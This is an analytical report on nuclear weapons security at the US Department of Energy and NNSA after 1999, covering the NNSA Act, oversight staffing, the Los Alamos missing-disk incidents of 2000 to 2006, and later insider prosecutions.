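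So many investigators had found the same problems at DOE that the evidence they had persisted is strong, but the evidence that DOE's structure had caused them is weaker. The panel compared DOE with agencies such as NASA, which it said had done good science with respectable security, and called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort". But NASA does not design warheads, and foreign spies have had different reasons to target it. The panel's stronger evidence was the abandoned reforms, which showed that changes depending on one official's interest did not last.

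### Two ways to separate the weapons program

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board offered two solutions in *Reorganization*, its chapter on structure, and expressed no preference between them. Congress could create a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, whose director would report only to the Secretary of Energy, or a fully independent agency that reported to the President. The board said either agency would need its own lawyers, personnel office, budget, inspector general, and heads of security and counterintelligence. It also said only an act of Congress should be able to change the agency's mission or move it elsewhere.

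The panel firmly opposed transferring the laboratories to the Defense Department. It also wanted them to keep working with foreign scientists and DOE's other laboratories, because isolation would damage the research they existed to do.

An independent agency would have been free of the Energy Department's interference, but it would have had no cabinet secretary to argue for it. A semi-autonomous agency within the department would have a secretary's support, but the secretary might still want to run the agency. The panel warned that reorganization alone "almost certainly will not be sufficient", because security depended mostly on the attitudes of the people at the laboratories. Rudman (1999) testified that only days earlier, in the middle of the scandal, investigators had found "business as usual" at some levels of the laboratories.

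### What the NNSA Act changed

Congress chose to make the NNSA a semi-autonomous agency. Title XXXII of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, usually called the NNSA Act, created it effective March 1, 2000. Its administrator is also an under secretary of energy and controls NNSA's budget, staff, contracts and security. The administrator can set NNSA-specific policies unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them.

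The most unusual provision limits who may give orders to NNSA employees and contractors. They answer to the administrator and the administrator's deputies. The Secretary can direct them only through the administrator, and can delegate that power only to the Deputy Secretary. No other DOE official may direct them. A security specialist at DOE headquarters who thinks Los Alamos is storing disks badly, for instance, can advise NNSA or complain to the Secretary but cannot tell the laboratory to change.

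Officials call NNSA semi-autonomous because it answers to the Secretary but not to the rest of the department. The Secretary's department-wide orders still generally apply to it. DOE therefore kept its policy staff, and NNSA built up its own.

Congress also gave NNSA a chief of defense nuclear security, to protect its sites, material and computers, and a chief of defense nuclear counterintelligence. Both reported to the administrator and could go directly to the Secretary. NNSA got its own general counsel and a separate budget, as the Rudman panel had wanted, but not its own inspector general.

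The separation started badly. When Clinton signed the act in October 1999, he told Energy Secretary Bill Richardson to perform the administrator's duties. Richardson then gave several DOE officials, including the heads of security and counterintelligence, second jobs in the new agency. The same people would have run both organizations, so Congress banned most such dual appointments in 2000. John Gordon, an Air Force general, became the first administrator that summer. NNSA's *Plan for Organizing the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2001), which the agency sent to Congress that May, still included a review of roles and responsibilities.

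### Fines for contractors

In a separate part of the same defense act, Congress let DOE fine contractors for breaking its rules on classified and sensitive information. DOE could already fine them for nuclear safety violations, but for security failures it had mainly been able to cut their fees or threaten their contracts.

The law allowed a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, an amount DOE now adjusts for inflation. The operating contractor is liable even if an employee committed the violation. For certain nonprofit contractors, the fines in any year cannot exceed the fees DOE paid them that year. Congress also required DOE to write fee reductions for security violations into its contracts. DOE did not finish its procedures for imposing the fines until 2005.

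A single fine is trivial for a company running a laboratory with a budget of billions of dollars. But fines for several violations can add up, and a public penalty may hurt the company's bid for its next contract. Like penalties for individual employees, the fines may also discourage reporting. They will probably do more good if DOE is lenient about violations that are reported promptly and saves large fines for concealment or repeated neglect.

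### Counterintelligence splits and rejoins

Clinton's 1998 directive gave DOE a counterintelligence office that reported directly to the Secretary. The Rudman panel wanted the new agency to have its own counterintelligence chief, and by 2000 DOE had two counterintelligence offices, one for NNSA's sites and one for the rest of the department. This arrangement was one of the first parts of the reform to be reversed.

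The split made some sense in theory, because weapon designers are more attractive targets than most particle physicists. But spies and visiting scientists do not limit their contacts to one group of laboratories. If a foreign visitor to a DOE science laboratory befriended a Livermore designer, each office might have only some of the relevant information.

In 2006 DOE combined its own intelligence and counterintelligence offices, and in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007 Congress let the department absorb NNSA's counterintelligence office as well. NNSA kept its security chief. These changes reunited the department's counterintelligence staff but left them separate from the security staff, and GAO later linked that separation to weaknesses in the insider threat program.

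### What later reviews found

Congress eventually asked a 12-member panel whether the NNSA arrangement was working. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. Their 2014 report called the government's management of the weapons complex "inefficient and ineffective", a phrase the National Academies later quoted. The report covered management in general, including budgets and construction, so it is only indirect evidence about insider threats.

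The panel concluded that DOE and NNSA had overlapping headquarters staffs and that nobody was clearly responsible for the mission. Mies (2016), in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies*, explained why this was predictable. The weapons program made up over 40 percent of DOE's budget, and the Secretary had to certify the stockpile's safety and performance to the President every year, so no secretary was going to give up control of it. Mies also called it "naïve of Congress" to expect a new organization to fix the problem without a change of culture. The Rudman panel had given a similar warning in 1999.

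In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists broke into a protected area at the Y-12 plant, which stores highly enriched uranium. They were outsiders, but Norman Augustine, who had reviewed the break-in for the Secretary of Energy, linked it to complicated management and lapses in accountability (*Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman Mr. Norman Augustine*, 2016).

The panel wanted to replace NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security more firmly under the Secretary. The Secretary would set policy, and a director with a term of at least six years would have clear authority to carry it out. Augustine called full independence a "very inferior second-best option", the Exchange Monitor reported. Representative Mac Thornberry, who had helped create NNSA, had already warned the panel against going back to the old DOE, which he thought had been worse.

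Thornberry's objection has some force. The panel documented NNSA's faults, but it could not show how the laboratories would have fared if Congress had not created the agency in 1999. The panel's plan also relies heavily on a secretary who understands nuclear weapons. Ernest Moniz, the physicist who was secretary at the time, did, but the Rudman panel had found that many of his predecessors had little background in national security. A long-serving director would help only if the secretary let the director do the job.

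The two panels also disagreed about how to pay contractors. The Rudman panel had admired an agency whose contractors could lose performance fees over poor security. The Augustine-Mies panel wanted fixed fees, because competing for performance awards had drawn effort away from the work. A fixed fee might make a laboratory more open about its problems, but it would also remove one of the government's easier ways to punish neglect.

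Congress kept the NNSA as it was. A National Academies panel later found that weak national leadership and poor relations with the Defense Department, two of the five problems Augustine and Mies had identified, had eased. It did not say the same of overlapping authority, management practices or relations with contractors.

The NNSA Act probably gave the weapons program more attention and a clearer chain of command on paper, but there is little public evidence that it made a spy or a careless employee easier to stop. Comparing security incidents before and after 2000 would be a fair test, but even good figures would be hard to interpret because the laboratories changed their computers, reporting rules and screening in the same years.

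### Fewer officials to check on the laboratories

However it is organized, NNSA needs federal employees to check its contractors' work. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, its federal workforce fell from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, a drop of 11.9 percent. NNSA had been expanding until presidential directives in early 2025 led it to limit hiring and halt its workforce planning. It now oversees about 70,000 contractor personnel, or roughly 40 for each federal employee.

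In February 2025 the Trump administration fired about 300 NNSA employees and then rushed to rehire many of them, according to *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (Flatoff, 2025). Most of the firings cannot have lasted, because *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post that goes through GAO's figures, puts involuntary departures at only 45 since fiscal year 2023. NNSA lost more people to retirement and resignation. Over four quarters, 256 employees left and NNSA hired 35, even though the federal hiring freeze exempted national security jobs.

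NNSA officials told GAO that the cuts had forced them to scale back some oversight, including of nuclear materials security, a finding that *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) also highlights. Security oversight staff shrank by about 40 percent at one field office, which GAO did not name, according to Bureaucracy Times. The Los Alamos field office lost about 18 percent of its staff overall.

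Contractors employ the guards and keep the inventories, so having fewer federal staff does not mean that plutonium is going unguarded. But federal staff are supposed to notice when a contractor's guards are badly trained or its records don't add up, and such problems are likely to last longer when fewer people are checking. The contractor has some incentive to overlook its own failures, particularly if it could be fined for them.

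The shortage began before 2025. GAO's *Actions to Recruit and Retain Federal Staff Could Be Improved* (2024) found that NNSA planned to request about 200 fewer positions than the agency's own study had found it needed. For fiscal year 2027, NNSA has requested $577 million for federal salaries and expenses, 10 percent more than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The money could pay for new staff, but they will need time to learn a site well enough to spot what its contractor has missed. Officials also hope that AI will make the remaining staff more efficient, though they told GAO that limited expertise and restrictions on classified work are holding back its use.

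## What happened when classified disks went missing at Los Alamos?

On June 1, 2000, when NNSA was three months old, the director of Los Alamos learned that two hard drives full of weapon data had disappeared. In 2004 the laboratory shut down over two disks that turned out never to have existed, and in 2006 police found classified files in an archivist's home. Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign government obtained anything in any of these cases.

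### Two hard drives behind a photocopier

The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of mostly volunteer laboratory scientists who would try to find and disarm a terrorist's nuclear bomb. Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and fitted into a laptop the team could take into the field. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to review the loss. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), warned that the data could help a hostile country or group develop a weapon.

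On May 7, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, team members went to the vault to move the drives to safety and found them gone. The rules gave them eight hours to report this, but the director did not hear for more than three weeks. Some employees told Baker and Hamilton that the drives did not count as missing until May 30, when the team confirmed that another laboratory had not borrowed them for an exercise. Managers rightly rejected this reading of the rules. It may still be an honest account of what the team was thinking, since they would have found a loan much easier to accept than a theft.

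On June 16 searchers found both drives behind a photocopier, in a room they had already searched. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* thought someone had been too frightened to come forward and had dropped them there.

The drives may have been missing for much longer than the team knew. The last full inventory was in January, and the FBI suspected they had been gone since March 28, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000). Twenty-six team members could enter the vault freely. The laboratory's director, John Browne, conceded that one of them could have taken the drives home and copied them, according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000).

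The FBI closed the case in January 2001 without learning who had moved the drives. It found no evidence of outside involvement or of damage to national security, according to Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001). This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not prove that nobody copied the drives.

Investigators had few records to work from. Browne (2000), in *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne*, told Congress that in 1992 the government had stopped requiring laboratories to track individual Secret weapon documents, to save money, and that Los Alamos had dropped the practice by 1993. Nobody logged who entered the vault during working hours. Staff could also pass a classified item to a colleague without recording it, so that "everybody owns it--and therefore nobody does." Browne estimated that listing the laboratory's roughly six million classified items again would cost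 at least $60 million, and keeping the list current would cost about $25 million a year.

Baker and Hamilton found that nobody was clearly in charge of the team's security. Some DOE officials thought the laboratory was responsible, while laboratory managers thought DOE was. Baker and Hamilton also recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy on security mistakes, because it made employees afraid to report them. Federal agents had arrested Wen Ho Lee less than five months before the team discovered the drives were missing, and a scientist who had only mislaid a drive could reasonably fear prosecution.

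Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the University of California, which ran the laboratory, proposed disciplining people up to Browne over the three-week delay. The university later said it had taken action but would not say against whom. DOE extended the university's contract for three years anyway. Nobody seems to have estimated the incident's cost in dollars. Baker and Hamilton thought the worst known consequence was the damage to morale and productivity at Los Alamos.

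### Two disks that never existed

In December 2003 Los Alamos lost track of ten classified disks. Officials thought staff might have destroyed them as planned without logging it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. On July 7, 2004, the laboratory reported two more disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection.

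Peter Nanos, who had succeeded Browne as director, stopped almost all work at the laboratory on July 16. The following week DOE ordered every site to stop using classified removable media, such as disks and portable hard drives, until the site had counted them. The laboratory put as many as 19 employees on leave, according to SpaceWar, including 15 scientists who had access to the disks.

In January 2005 DOE concluded that the disks had never existed, and a separate FBI investigation supported this, CBS News reported. According to a DOE memo quoted in Mason's *‘Missing’ top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*, staff had entered bar codes in the register for disks they expected to make but never did.

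Two employees had signed an inventory sheet showing that the disks were there, although nobody had counted them. A proper inventory would have exposed the empty entries. Nanos fired both employees. He told Congress that the laboratory might have solved the mystery quickly if they had not signed the sheet, according to the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

### What the shutdown cost

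Most office work and unclassified computing resumed by mid-August 2004, but the laboratory did not fully reopen until May 2005. The laboratory estimated the shutdown's cost at $121 million, and NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) found neither figure accurate. GAO could not produce its own estimate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the shutdown.

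| Cost | Laboratory's estimate | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labor on research programs | $74 million | $196 million |
| Support and administration | $23 million | $154 million |
| Materials, subcontractors and other | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $121 million | $370 million |

The laboratory's and NNSA's estimates of the shutdown's cost differ mainly in how they treat work that had partly resumed. GAO gives the example of a unit with labor costs of $10,000 a day that spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work restarted, the laboratory would count only the remaining $6,000 a day as a cost of the shutdown, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until all of the unit's work had restarted.

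The laboratory's estimate also left out administrative staff who were back at work but supporting programs that were still closed. Including them would have raised the estimate to about $155 million. NNSA acknowledged that its own figure was too high, so the true cost was probably between $155 million and $370 million. Other DOE sites reported spending another $13.2 million, mostly on counting and registering their own disks.

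The two bad records account for only part of the shutdown's cost, because Nanos was also responding to a series of accidents, including two in which workers narrowly escaped electrocution. During the shutdown, staff identified nearly 3,500 safety and security problems, 430 of which they had to fix before work could restart. The decision provoked a revolt among Nanos's scientists, but he defended it as "absolutely the right thing to do". Almost all the delayed weapons programs had caught up by the end of September 2005.

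NNSA cut the university's management fee for the year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million (NNSA 2005). This was the largest such cut ever imposed on a national laboratory, but it was a tiny fraction of what the shutdown cost. The government paid nearly all of that cost.

### The archivist's flash drive

On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos answered a call at Jessica Quintana's home and searched it as part of a drug investigation. They found a flash drive containing images of classified documents, along with several hundred pages that seemed to be classified. Quintana, who was 22, had worked for a laboratory subcontractor, scanning classified documents into an archive that weapon designers could search.

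The Secretary of Energy asked the department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, how this could have happened. Friedman, in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, described a secure room in which the computers were badly exposed:

- The USB ports on the classified computers were open, so anyone who could reach them could copy files to a flash drive.
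- The racks holding the computers were unlocked. The laboratory had bought lockable racks after an incident in 2002, but then decided that computers inside vaults did not need them.
- Managers had given the archivist access to a high-speed classified printer that the job did not require. The room was so noisy that co-workers could not hear it running.

After the Wen Ho Lee case, Richardson ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified files onto unclassified devices. DOE never wrote the order into its permanent policy. In the spring of 2006, months before the police search, computer staff at Los Alamos warned one another by email that it "would be a simple matter to plug some recording device" into an open port. They copied NNSA's local office on the messages, but the laboratory did not adopt a general solution.

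No one was checking closely, either. Some employees both ran classified computers and were responsible for securing them, so they were in effect approving their own work. NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the laboratory's classified systems, and they had no time to visit the systems. DOE's independent inspectors normally came every two years but had not completed an inspection for about four.

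In 2007 Quintana pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, the unauthorized removal of classified material, and received two years' probation. Her lawyer said she had taken the work home to catch up. Prosecutors did not allege that she had passed the material to anyone.

That July DOE proposed fining the University of California $3 million, using the power Congress had given it in 1999. It proposed a $300,000 fine for Los Alamos National Security, the company that had taken over the laboratory in June 2006. The division seems fair, since most of the weaknesses dated from when the university ran the laboratory. NNSA's administrator, Linton Brooks, had already lost his job in January, when the Secretary of Energy asked him to resign over security failures.

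### Bar codes, libraries and blocked ports

Right after the 2000 incident, Los Alamos put bar codes on about 65,000 portable storage devices holding Secret weapon data. It began logging everyone who entered its 96 vaults and cut the number of people who could enter the weapon design area unescorted from about 1,300 to 600. Browne admitted that these measures might not have prevented the loss, but thought they would have made a violation easier to detect.

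The laboratory still had far too many disks to track. Many scientists kept their own in office safes, where a colleague with other duties occasionally counted them. After the false alarm in 2003, the laboratory began moving files to secure networks and destroying the disks. This reduced the number of items from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 before the shutdown, and to 20,000 by March 2005.

Los Alamos put the disks into 20 central libraries, where full-time staff counted them every day. Scientists now had to sign out a disk in the morning and return it by evening, and the librarian could not go home until every disk was back. Nanos told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2005 that some borrowers had to wear a large orange card around their necks as a reminder. Employees called it the "moron card".

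The daily count was probably the most useful change. In 2000 the FBI had to reconstruct up to five months of movements in and out of a vault that had no log. With a daily count, staff would notice a missing disk the same evening and know who had borrowed it.

But libraries can track only registered disks. Someone could have copied files to a flash drive that had no bar code while every registered disk was in its place. Preventing this requires blocking the USB ports. Before 2006, Los Alamos had done so in some offices with software or tamper-evident tape. After the police search, it reported that it had secured nearly all the vulnerable ports, collected its flash drives and ordered staff to lock every rack of classified computers. Friedman did not have time to verify that this work was complete.

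As a more thorough solution, DOE set a goal in May 2004 of moving classified computing to diskless workstations within five years. Files stay on a central server, and employees work on them from their desks, so there is no disk to lose or carry out. An employee may still be able to print a file or photograph the screen. An untrustworthy system administrator could also do more damage with central storage, because a server holds far more than any disk in a scientist's safe. Browne had warned in 2000 that concentrating information this way would require very strong security.

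### Why a bad record can look like a theft

An inventory compares a list with what is on the shelf. It can show that a listed disk is missing, but not whether someone stole it, left it in a drawer, destroyed it without logging it or never made it.

Clerical mistakes can easily outnumber thefts. Suppose one record in 10,000 lists a disk that does not exist. A laboratory with 80,000 records would then have eight "missing" disks even if every employee were honest, and one with 20,000 would have two. Reducing the number of disks therefore makes a report of a missing disk more credible and leaves less to steal.

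Frequent false alarms make people slower to react to real ones, because they learn to expect an innocent explanation. The emergency team's three-week delay in 2000 shows how much harm that assumption could do. But treating every discrepancy as espionage also does harm. If reporting a missing disk may shut down the laboratory and put a whole team on leave, an employee has a strong reason to keep looking quietly, or to sign the sheet and hope the disk turns up.

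In the 2004 case, false signatures made two disks that never existed seem real. The same habit could do more harm by hiding a real theft for months, since a stolen disk would still be listed in the inventory as present.

The three incidents call for different remedies. The 2004 incident began with a bad record, which the laboratory could have prevented by registering disks only once they existed and having a second person check the count. The 2000 case looks most like carelessness followed by concealment, though nobody has proved it. Sign-out logs and some leniency toward people who report a mistake at once would help there. Quintana broke the rules knowingly, so better records would not have stopped her, but a blocked port might have. If her lawyer's explanation was true, she acted without malice and wanted to finish her work, but a spy could have used the same open port.

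### Did the losses stop?

Public figures do not show whether Los Alamos lost fewer disks after these reforms, but the laboratory did cut its collection from 80,000 disks to 20,000. If the rate of loss per disk stayed the same, that would have reduced losses by three-quarters.

In June 2008, GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) described the 2006 case as the latest in a series of high-profile incidents stretching back almost a decade. This implies that nothing comparable had come to light in the 20 months since, but that is only weak evidence of improvement, because such incidents had been years apart even before the reforms.

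Even a complete count of reported losses would be hard to interpret. Daily inventories reveal losses that nobody would have noticed before, so the count could rise while security improved. It could also fall because employees had become afraid to report. In 2000 Browne said that Los Alamos averaged about 40 security incidents a year, most of them minor and reported by the staff themselves. He said he would be suspicious if a workforce of 8,000 reported only a few.

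## Who has been prosecuted since 2000, and how were they caught?

Since 2000, federal prosecutors have convicted at least seven people who had worked for DOE or at its sites, besides Jessica Quintana, the Los Alamos archivist. Four dealt with FBI agents posing as foreign officials. The other three lied to DOE about their foreign contacts or travel. The government has not publicly credited computer monitoring or a colleague's tip with exposing any of the seven.

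### The Mascheronis' offer to Venezuela

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had immigrated from Argentina, joined Los Alamos in 1979 and spent nearly eight years in its weapon design division. In 1988 federal investigators looked into his security infractions, and one colleague told them that Mascheroni "would knowingly divulge classified information" to win support for his projects. He lost his clearance and left the laboratory that year.

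Mascheroni then lobbied Congress for years to take up his ideas about lasers and nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum as to Defendant Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni* (2015), he often threatened to work for a foreign power if Congress refused him a hearing. After an unpleasant exchange in Washington in the fall of 2007, he went to the Venezuelan embassy. He also told its staff by email that he had worked in the division that designs nuclear weapons.

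In March 2008 Mascheroni met "Luis Jimenez", an FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official, and did most of the talking. He said he could help Venezuela build a bomb within ten years, using plutonium from a secret underground reactor, while an open reactor above ground produced electricity. Under his plan, Venezuela would build 30 or 40 bombs, test one in the Pacific, and then warn the United States that it could knock out New York's electricity with the pulse from a nuclear explosion above the city.

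The Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010) describes how the deal proceeded. Mascheroni called himself "Luke", opened a dedicated email account and made deliveries through a post office box. In July 2008 the agent gave him 12 questions, supposedly from Venezuelan experts. That November Mascheroni left a disk containing a coded 132-page document, "A Deterrence Program for Venezuela", for which he wanted $793,000. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, edited the document. She still worked at Los Alamos, where she had held a clearance and her job included technical writing and editing.

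The agent paid $20,000 in cash in June 2009. On the way to collect it, Mascheroni told his wife that he was doing the work for money and was "not an American anymore". He delivered another 39 pages in July, began applying for an Argentine passport, and asked foreign bankers about accounts that the US tax authorities would not see.

FBI agents questioned the couple and searched their home on October 19, 2009. Mascheroni first denied knowing Jimenez. He later said he had hoped the FBI would get him his hearing in Congress. He then said he had meant to talk Venezuela out of building a bomb, but nothing he had written for Jimenez argued against one. The agents found classified Los Alamos papers in the house, some marked Secret.

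A grand jury indicted the Mascheronis in September 2010. It charged no Venezuelan official and did not allege that Venezuela had sought or received any classified information.

The two sides disagreed about how useful the documents would have been. The documents contained Restricted Data on explosive yields and on the amounts of nuclear material and high explosive that weapons need. David Crandall, a former chief scientist at NNSA, thought the program could work if a team of scientists developed it. A classification expert hired by the defense thought the design probably would not work, but conceded that some of the data would help a country that wanted a bomb. Prosecutors never claimed that Mascheroni had handed over a blueprint. He was probably a greater danger than the documents, since he planned to move to Venezuela and keep advising its scientists.

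Pedro and Marjorie Mascheroni pleaded guilty in June 2013, though Pedro later tried to withdraw his plea. Marjorie was sentenced to a year and a day in prison in August 2014. Pedro was sentenced to five years in January 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015). The plea agreement capped his sentence at five and a half years, while federal guidelines recommended at least seventeen and a half for passing the data. Prosecutors said they accepted the cap partly because a trial might have exposed more secrets.

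They have not said how the FBI first learned of him. Agents had recorded one of his phone calls by March 29, 2008, the day before he met Jimenez, so his approach to the embassy is the most likely lead. His threats to Congress might also have attracted attention.

### Two other sellers who went to foreign embassies

Roy Lynn Oakley was a laborer at a former uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which a DOE contractor was dismantling. He also escorted other workers and held a clearance. In 2006 he smuggled out six pieces of equipment he was supposed to break up, according to CBS News' *FBI Sting Nabs Janitor Selling Nuke Parts*. They included three four-inch tubes of "barrier", the material that separates the lighter uranium needed for bombs from the heavier kind. The technology was old but still classified.

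Oakley phoned the French embassy and two French consulates. The French turned him down and told the FBI. In January 2007 he sold the parts to an undercover agent for $200,000 in cash. Fox News reported that his lawyer called the parts "trash" and that officials hinted he was in debt. He pleaded guilty in 2009 to disclosing Restricted Data, under an agreement for six years in prison.

Charles Eccleston worked for DOE and then for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power. The commission dismissed him in 2010, and he moved to the Philippines. In 2013 he walked into a foreign embassy in Manila and offered to sell more than 5,000 email accounts belonging to staff at a US energy agency. FBI agents posing as that country's officials bought about 1,200 addresses from him, all of which turned out to be publicly available.

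Eccleston then offered to help attack DOE's computers. In January 2015 he emailed about 80 DOE employees an invitation to a nuclear energy conference, with a link he thought would install a virus. The FBI had supplied the link, which was harmless. The Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Employee Sentenced to Prison* reports that he was sentenced to 18 months in prison and quotes a prosecutor who attributed his crime to "spite".

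An undercover operation can produce a crime that would not otherwise have happened, so it matters how far each man had gone before the FBI got involved. Oakley had already taken the parts and looked for a buyer. Mascheroni gave Jimenez a classified presentation at their second meeting, months before the agent sent any questions. Eccleston's case is less clear because he plainly wanted to do harm but had only public email addresses to sell until the FBI gave him what he thought was a virus. In the FBI's defense, a real foreign intelligence service could have given him a working virus.

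### Lies to counterintelligence officers

Jianyu Huang, a naturalized US citizen from China, worked at a nanotechnology center at Sandia and had no access to classified information. Before traveling to a conference in China in 2011, he told a counterintelligence officer that he would not take any government equipment. He took his DOE laptop anyway, and customs officers seized it from his baggage when he came back 18 days later. Sandia fired him in April 2012, and the FBI arrested him that June.

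Prosecutors also alleged that Huang had used DOE equipment since 2009 to do research for Chinese companies and universities. His guilty plea covered only the false statement and the laptop, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Sandia Corporation Scientist Sentenced for Taking Government Property to China*. His lawyer had said that Huang often collaborated with foreign scientists, KRWG (2014) reported. Huang received a year and a day in prison.

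Turab Lookman had worked at Los Alamos for about 20 years. In June 2018 a counterintelligence officer asked him about Thousand Talents, a Chinese government program that recruits people with knowledge of foreign technology. Lookman falsely denied that it had recruited him or that he had applied for a job with it. Prosecutors also accused him of hiding the contact on a security questionnaire in 2017, according to The Washington Times (2020), but they dropped that charge when he pleaded guilty to lying to the officer. In September 2020 a judge sentenced him to five years' probation and fined him $75,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation* (2020).

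Portia Anyamba, a former brigadier general in the South African air force, worked in the national security office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2023 and 2024. While applying for a clearance, she regularly communicated with a South African intelligence officer based at the embassy in Washington. On the questionnaire, she denied having continuing contact with foreigners or recent contact with foreign officials. She also asked her references not to "mention anything about the embassy".

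FBI agents watched Anyamba meet the officer in Knoxville in February 2024. He later asked her to bring a laptop to another meeting that November, but the FBI stopped her on the way and took it. She pleaded guilty to acting as a foreign agent and lying on the form. In June 2026 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Oak Ridge National Laboratory Employee Sentenced To Federal Prison* (2026). Prosecutors announced no charge of passing classified information.

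Lying on a form is much easier to prove than spying. Prosecutors need to show that the answer was false, that the person knew it, and that it mattered. They don't have to show that anyone passed on a secret, or discuss secrets in court. Questionnaires and travel interviews can therefore be useful even when a dishonest employee passes them, because they record the lie.

### Lookman and the China Initiative

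The Justice Department listed Lookman's case under its China Initiative, according to APA Justice, an Asian American advocacy group. The department started the initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and technology theft. But it charged many of the academics it pursued with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, not with spying.

Some of these prosecutions failed. In 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, with hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for a DOE grant. They dropped the case a year later, reportedly after DOE officials told them he had not been required to disclose the affiliations. Prosecutors also accused Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of concealing a Chinese post from NASA. The jury deadlocked, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021.

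Critics argued that the Justice Department's China Initiative treated paperwork errors as a sign of espionage and singled out scientists of Chinese descent. *MIT Technology Review* counted the initiative's cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because many cases were still open. In February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative. He said he had seen no evidence of bias, but that grouping the cases had created a harmful impression of it.

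The case against Lookman was stronger than the one against Chen because Lookman lied in answer to a direct question, while Chen's case depended on what a grant application required. The officer who questioned Lookman was responsible for spotting foreign recruitment at a weapons laboratory, and could not do that job if employees lied. Still, applying to Thousand Talents was not a crime, and DOE did not bar its laboratory employees from such programs until 2019. Prosecutors did not charge Lookman with giving China anything. DOE could have revoked his clearance over the lie, which would probably have ended his weapons work without a criminal case.

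Judges have given different sentences for similar lies. Lookman avoided a six-month prison term, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Ex-LANL Physicist Gets 5 Years Probation, $75K Fine* (2020). Meyya Meyyappan, a NASA scientist, got 30 days in prison for lying about a post at a Chinese university that paid an estimated $1.4 million over five years, according to FedScoop's *Ex-NASA scientist imprisoned for ‘long-running deception’ working in China*. Simon Ang, an Arkansas professor, got a year and a day for lying to the FBI about patents in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Former University of Arkansas Professor Sentenced to a Year and a Day*.

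### What first exposed each person?

| Person | Motive | Clearance at the time | Route of detection | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedro Mascheroni | Money, recognition and anger at the government | None; lost about 20 years earlier | Not disclosed; probably his approach to the embassy, then an FBI sting | Under six months from the approach |
| Marjorie Mascheroni | Not clear; helped her husband | Had held one as a Los Alamos employee | Same FBI investigation | Not disclosed |
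| Roy Oakley | Money, possibly because of debt | Held one | French officials told the FBI, which set up a sting | About three months |
| Charles Eccleston | Money and spite | No sign of one; dismissed in 2010 | Visit to an embassy, then an FBI sting | Less than a year |
| Jianyu Huang | Not established | No access to classified information | Customs officers found the laptop | 18 days for the laptop |
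| Turab Lookman | Not established | Not stated; completed a security questionnaire in 2017 | Not disclosed | Under two and a half years from questionnaire to indictment |
| Portia Anyamba | Not established; worked for South Africa | None; had applied | Not disclosed; the FBI already knew of the officer she met | At most 14 months after she joined the laboratory |

FBI stings provided the main evidence against four of the seven people. The FBI got Oakley's name from the French, and Eccleston also came to its attention through an embassy. In the other three cases, the charges were based on lies told in vetting and travel interviews, but nothing public shows that a background check uncovered any of them.

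Embassies matter so much because a volunteer spy has to find a buyer. The buyer may refuse and call the FBI, or the FBI may already be watching the embassy. Much the same happened to Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer in the naval reactor program, which NNSA and the Navy run together, when he offered submarine reactor designs to a foreign government. That government told the FBI, ExchangeMonitor reported. A spy recruited and trained by a competent foreign service would not have to take this risk.

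These cases do not show that computer monitoring is useless. Pedro Mascheroni and Eccleston no longer had government accounts to monitor, and Oakley stole metal parts. Prosecutors may also have left monitoring out of their public accounts to avoid revealing how it works. In 2023, GAO found that DOE had not yet extended user monitoring to all its classified networks, so some insiders may have faced little risk of being detected this way.

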